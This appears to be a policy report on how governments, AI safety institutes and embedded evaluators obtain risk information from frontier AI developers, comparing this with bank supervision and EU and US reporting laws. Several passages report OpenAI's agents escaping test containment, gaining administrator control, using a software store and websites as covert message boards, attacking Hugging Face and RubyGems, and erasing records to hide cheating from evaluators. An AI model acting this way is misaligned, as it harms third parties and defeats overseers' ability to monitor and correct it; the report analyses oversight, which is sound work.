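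Employees may also hesitate to volunteer information to Apollo because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information with outside safety collaborators. The dismissals could have this effect whether or not they were justified. All three researchers said publicly that the new arrangements fall short of Altman's promise.

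OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The planned work already includes some material that no government tester is known to have seen. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results are used in deciding whether to release a model.

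### Who receives the findings

Embedded evaluators mainly report to the developer and the public. Apollo will publish two reports, and METR publishes its own assessments. Goodfire's findings go primarily to OpenAI's researchers, who can use them to improve a model. The announced terms don't require any evaluator to send findings to AISI or CAISI.

Charnock and colleagues propose a more formal route. A senior employee would be accountable for responding to each recommendation, much as a senior manager at a British bank answers for a particular area. Unresolved serious concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that body didn't resolve them, the evaluator would take particularly serious concerns to the government. Charnock and colleagues also want a detailed public report at least every quarter, and a published plan from the developer saying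 which recommendations it will adopt.

Embedding may achieve little without such a route. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators' findings must influence decisions about frontier development. A government could set up the last stage fairly easily by naming an official to receive these reports, but that official would still need the power to act on them.

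### The White House accord

The one-page accord that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026 also provides for outside checks. It describes four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees them.

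On paper, this arrangement resembles a bank's, where risk managers, internal auditors, external auditors and the board's audit committee check one another's work. But Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify how to test a model. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. A developer can therefore choose its own auditor and help write the standards the auditor applies.

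The year-end deadline for hiring an auditor comes from a 3 December meeting between the White House and the companies. The signatories also agreed to form the internal team by year-end and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment on board committees is weaker, since companies will only "aim" to have one meet by that date.

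OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessments may satisfy the accord because it defines an evaluator loosely. However, Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which an auditor would normally check. METR's broader remit at Anthropic fits the accord's description better.

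### What happened at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023 even though its supervisors had access to documents and staff that no AI institute has, which makes it a difficult example for anyone who wants to model AI oversight on bank supervision. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

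The examiners knew about several serious weaknesses. In late 2021 they criticised the bank's planning for sudden withdrawals. In May 2022 they found fault with its board, risk management and internal audit, and that summer they lowered its management rating. The bank also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, which any supervisor who met regularly with risk staff would have noticed.

They were slower to see how dangerous these weaknesses were together. The bank had put a large share of its deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of the deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. Examiners had noticed problems in how the bank managed interest-rate risk but still rated that area satisfactory, and they were planning to downgrade it when the bank failed.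 Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

Barr's review gives several reasons for the delay. The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, which moved it to a different supervisory group with stricter standards, and the new team needed time to get to know the bank. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion. In 2022 supervisors began preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, but they had not finished it when the bank failed.

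More access would probably not have saved the bank, because the examiners already had enough information to demand faster repairs. Likewise, a right to interview risk staff would be much less useful to the AI institutes without someone able and willing to act on the answers. AISI might learn that a developer's monitors had failed repeatedly but be able only to advise the developer, tell ministers and perhaps publish.

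However, publication may be more useful in overseeing AI developers than in overseeing banks. If the Federal Reserve had published its findings on Silicon Valley Bank in 2022, it might have started the run it was trying to prevent. A report that a developer has ignored its own risk staff wouldn't cause a similar collapse, and it might push customers or the board to demand that the developer fix the problem. An institute without legal powers could get some problems fixed this way, but only if the developer kept inviting it back.

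### US supervision since 2025

American bank supervision has become less demanding since Barr's review. In a November 2025 statement of principles, the Federal Reserve told examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documents that don't pose such risks. That month it also relaxed its rating system, so a large bank can now count as well managed despite a deficient rating in one of three areas. In October, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had proposed limiting many formal findings to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances.

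Supporters of the changes can argue that examiners wrote 31 findings on Silicon Valley Bank and still underestimated the two risks that destroyed it, rising interest rates and deposit withdrawals. Opponents can reply that weak governance was the earliest warning, and that examiners who have to prove financial harm first will act even later. The opponents' case seems stronger for AI. A developer can't calculate its likely losses from a model that evades control, so poor governance may be the only evidence an examiner gets before an incident.

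The Federal Reserve also announced plans in October 2025 to cut its Washington supervision and regulation division by about 30%, from nearly 500 people to around 350, by the end of 2026. The regional reserve banks employ most of its examiners, so the overall percentage cut is smaller. Even so, people who propose the bank model for AI should say whether they mean supervision before or after these changes. Examiners still have the legal right to question staff, but the American agencies have become more reluctant to turn what they hear into formal demands.

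### Capture, staffing and cost

Regulatory capture happens when a supervisor begins to serve the interests of the industry it supervises. Resident examiners are especially exposed because they work with the bank's employees every day. After the 2008 crisis, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision and found that its examiners had deferred too much to banks. The OCC tries to limit the problem by moving the lead examiner at each large bank to another post about every five years.

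Embedded evaluators have less protection than bank examiners because Anthropic and OpenAI can choose their evaluators and decline to renew the arrangement, which a bank can't do with its examiner. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, keep full editorial control, and accept no reward that depends on their findings.

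Faculty would struggle to meet the condition on commercial business. Anthropic is paying Faculty directly for its work. Anthropic and Accenture, Faculty's parent company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also has a large business helping clients use Anthropic's models. Faculty may do excellent technical work, but an outsider would have reason to discount a favourable verdict.

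METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. The field is small enough that most qualified evaluators will know people at the developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors. OpenAI's new protocols also cover conflicts of interest and waiting periods.

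To protect trade secrets, developers have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A strict ban would have prevented METR from working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, unless it applied only to individual employees. METR already keeps its embedded team's work from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. These restrictions protect secrets, but they also prevent evaluators from comparing companies. Such comparisons make bank supervisors useful, because a supervisor who has seen how other banks handle a risk can tell a bank that its controls are unusually weak.

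Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". They would have to read the internal reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests. Six evaluators would still be more per employee than the on-site OCC examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank had about 260,000 employees and one examiner for every 4,000. Even if Anthropic had 10,000 employees, it would have one evaluator for every 1,700. But this comparison counts only employees and leaves out the company's AI agents, which produce far more material than its staff could, as METR discovered at OpenAI.

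The institutes would have trouble providing such teams themselves. AISI has just over 100 technical staff for all its work, so placing six people at each of five developers would use almost 30% of them. CAISI would find it harder still, because its whole budget is about $10 million. Thirty evaluators would cost $9 million a year at $300,000 each in salary and overheads, which is probably a low estimate because developers also want to hire these people.

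METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its own funding update, so a nonprofit may currently be better placed than CAISI to do this work. But donors can change their minds, and they don't answer to voters. The OCC charges every bank it supervises a fee, which gives it a steady income without letting any bank choose its examiners. Anthropic has said that evaluators' funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", and a fee on every large developer would be one way to pool it.

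## Laws that require developers to hand over risk information

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to give information about their models' risks to the European Commission or to state agencies, not to AISI or CAISI. The institutes may be able to get some of it second-hand, but the rules on sharing make this easier for regulators and federal agencies than for a British research body.

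### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. It sets the strictest rules for developers of the most capable models, who must test them, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, plus any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model and request its source code. Article 101 caps fines, including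 those for refusing to comply, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

A code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign have to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. Signatories to the safety and security chapter agree to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put one of the most capable models on the European market. The report covers how they assessed and reduced the risks, what outside evaluators found, and why they decided to release the model. It is the closest legal equivalent to the release memos that neither AISI nor CAISI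 is known to have seen.

The AI Office first used its powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported them by the 26th, so the earlier date is probably right. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

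These requests may have been less forceful than the headlines suggested. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request about some AI products, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. It is unclear whether companies can also decline to answer simple requests about models, since Article 101 also allows fines for failing to comply with requests about models.

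The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel that lets a developer's risk staff contact a regulator without going through their managers. Neither AISI nor CAISI is known to offer anything similar.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send confidential documents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

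New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers less time to report an incident and sets a higher fine for repeat violations. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises state-chartered banks. The office may benefit from its colleagues' experience questioning firms, although the act doesn't subject AI developers to bank-style examinations.

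| Law | What developers hand over | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Model Report | AI Office | By release in the EU | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the Act |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incident report | AI Office | Without undue delay; under the code, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Same |
| EU AI Act | Answers to information requests | AI Office | Set in each request | Same |
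| SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident report | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

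Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits, which California's SB 53 does not. An outside auditor can check whether staff followed the company's published framework, whereas California must mostly rely on the company's own account. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that all three states define a critical safety incident identically.

### What could reach AISI and CAISI

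SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government, so CAISI could receive them, but it doesn't authorize the state to pass on summaries of internal-use assessments. Arnold and Llerena call such restrictions confusing, because internal-use assessments are among the most likely sources of information about threats to national security, where the federal government takes the lead. SB 53 doesn't provide for any sharing with foreign governments, so AISI is in a worse position than CAISI.

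Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena see this as a way for the Commission to send useful information to the US. However, the paragraph refers to "regulatory authorities", and neither AISI nor CAISI is a regulator. Britain could perhaps name a regulator to receive a Model Report and then consult AISI, if the confidentiality agreement allowed that.

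It would be simpler for the developer to send AISI the report it has already written for EU regulators. This would take almost no extra work, and the developer could hardly object that the document was unfit for officials to read. Even if governments don't share reports with each other, the laws help the institutes a little, because an institute that knows a particular document exists can ask for it by name.

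### Models used only inside the company

The model mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI (2026). A risk assessment of such a model would be at least as useful to a government as one of a finished product, but the rules for getting one vary widely.

| | SB 53 | EU code | Agreements with AISI and CAISI |
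|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Model Report, if the model goes on the EU market | None known to be required |
| Reader | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office | Whoever the developer chooses |
| Timing | Usually every three months | By release | No known deadline |
| Level of detail | A summary | Full risk assessment and reasons for going ahead | Up to the developer |

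The code requires a Model Report when a model is released, so a prototype that never goes on sale wouldn't normally need one. The Act may not apply either. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks, and notes that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. A Commission official, however, argued that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

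SB 53 clearly covers internal use, but its quarterly schedule is slow. OpenAI's agents made their first documented attempt to get around their network restrictions on 8 May, and OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype 78 days later, on 25 July, so the whole episode could have fallen between two summaries. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if a company has to report only the risk assessments it does, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, it has a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring the company's published framework to cover risks from internal use, but the company writes that framework itself.

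A developer that kept such an assessment from AISI and CAISI would break no published term of its agreements with them.

### Notice of the attack on Hugging Face

No public record shows when AISI or CAISI learned of the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack, and it announced this the next day, so a private warning could have come only about a day earlier. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had contacted law enforcement and "other government authorities" but did not name CAISI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July. OpenAI's announcement cites AISI's tests as evidence of what such models can do but doesn't mention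 notifying AISI.

European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the news became public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). A spokesman confirmed OpenAI's notification on 23 July (EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). The AI Office's powers to enforce the AI Act against model developers were due to begin ten days later, which may have encouraged prompt reporting.

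None of the three published UK memoranda requires developers to report incidents, and no such duty appears in NIST's summaries of the American agreements. The closest commitment is Google DeepMind's promise to exchange information on emerging security risks.

Notice of the earlier failures would have been more useful than prompt notice of the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using an internal software store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and four days later the agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems. An institute with a right to hear about near misses could have questioned the decision to resume testing.

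The state laws might not have required a report even after the attack. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind has three conditions:

- the model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring;
- it does so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour;
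- the incident shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the attack met all three, partly because outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's technical report later described models trying to erase or alter records so that the evaluator wouldn't notice they had cheated. That strengthens the case for deception, but it is still hard to show an increased risk of catastrophe from an attack that injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to provide little more than the date and a brief summary.

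The European reporting threshold is also unclear. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that the Act may not cover future incidents. OpenAI filed no formal report on a May incident in which its agents targeted RubyGems, a public software repository, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Independent researchers revealed the incident. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. It also didn't report that its agents had used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

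By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations of harmful or unexpected activity by its models. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, was among those affected, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. The department may therefore have learned about the misbehaving models because they had affected its website, rather than through CAISI's testing agreement.

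### Whether legal powers would reduce cooperation

One argument for the voluntary system is that developers share so much with AISI and CAISI because neither is a regulator. An engineer can show AISI an unfinished filter or a list of known weaknesses without worrying that it will become evidence in an enforcement case. If AISI could impose fines, company lawyers would check every document first, and developers might hand over only what the law required. Testers could lose the frequent informal conversations with engineers that helped them find flaws in 2025.

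Claude Mythos Preview provides some evidence for this. AISI had tested the model by April 2026, while the Commission was still negotiating the terms of its own tests in late July, according to EFE. But the delay may not be due to the Commission's status as a regulator. Anthropic had already let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, analyse Mythos, and the Commission wanted terms that would protect essential infrastructure and keep sensitive information from the company. AISI also had years of experience testing Anthropic's models.

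OpenAI's handling of the RubyGems incident also fits the argument, since it suggests that a company may do no more than it thinks a law requires. However, OpenAI didn't voluntarily give an early public account of the incident either.

The main objection to relying on goodwill is that it can disappear without warning. For example, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, and the White House reportedly asked developers to delay AISI's access to other models. Legal powers don't have to end cooperation. Bank supervisors can compel disclosure and still talk regularly with bank staff, though strong confidentiality laws help.

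A government could get some of the benefits of both approaches by giving one body the power to demand documents and leaving the testing to another. Engineers would still deal with testers who couldn't fine their employer, but the company would know that a refusal might lead to a formal demand. The EU is instead combining the two roles in the Commission, which enforces the Act and, according to etailment, is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models. If OpenAI and Anthropic give the Commission as much access as they give AISI, the argument for keeping AISI purely voluntary will look much weaker.

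### UK proposals since November 2026

Labour promised in its election manifesto binding regulation on the few companies developing the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that a bill would make developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. A year later, the government had not introduced a bill, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece that proposed AISI as the regulator.

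The prime minister's statement of 30 November 2026 didn't announce an AI bill either. As 10 Downing Street set out, Burnham called for international agreement on four "guardrails":

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

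The second and third would fill large gaps in AISI's current arrangements if they became legal duties. For now they are aims for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree at the G20 summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Straits Times reported that Burnham acknowledged the world couldn't wait until then to act. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* suggested that his timetable could change dramatically. Even a signed compact would probably need national laws to bind developers.

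AISI's proposed standards should arrive sooner, since the government said AISI would publish details before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The standards could help without a new law if they specified which documents testers should receive and how quickly developers should report a failed safety control. A developer could still decline to follow them, but outsiders would have a clear standard to judge it against.

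The government promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require serious cyber attacks to be reported within 24 hours. The bill covers essential services such as health, energy and water, and adds data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. A hospital might have to report an attack by an AI agent under these rules, but that is a poor substitute for requiring the developer to report that its agents had escaped a test. The government also said the Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It didn't say how much would go to testing.

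### US proposals on CAISI

In 2024 Senators Maria Cantwell and Todd Young proposed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the US institute a basis in law while keeping its work with developers voluntary. It did not pass before that Congress ended in January 2025, and bills to give CAISI permanent standing had not passed by May 2026. Such a law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish or redirect CAISI, and might help it get a steadier budget. It would not by itself entitle CAISI to see developers' models or internal documents.

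Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit advanced models to a programme at the Department of Energy. Developers that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would give the government much stronger access than CAISI has, but through a different department.

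Some developers now want legislation too. In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed principles for an AI law, including risk assessments, testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK. President Trump has been dismissive, posting in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto, so compulsory access looks unlikely while he holds that view. A bill that made CAISI permanent without giving it new powers would have a better chance, because it would fit the voluntary approach of his June order.
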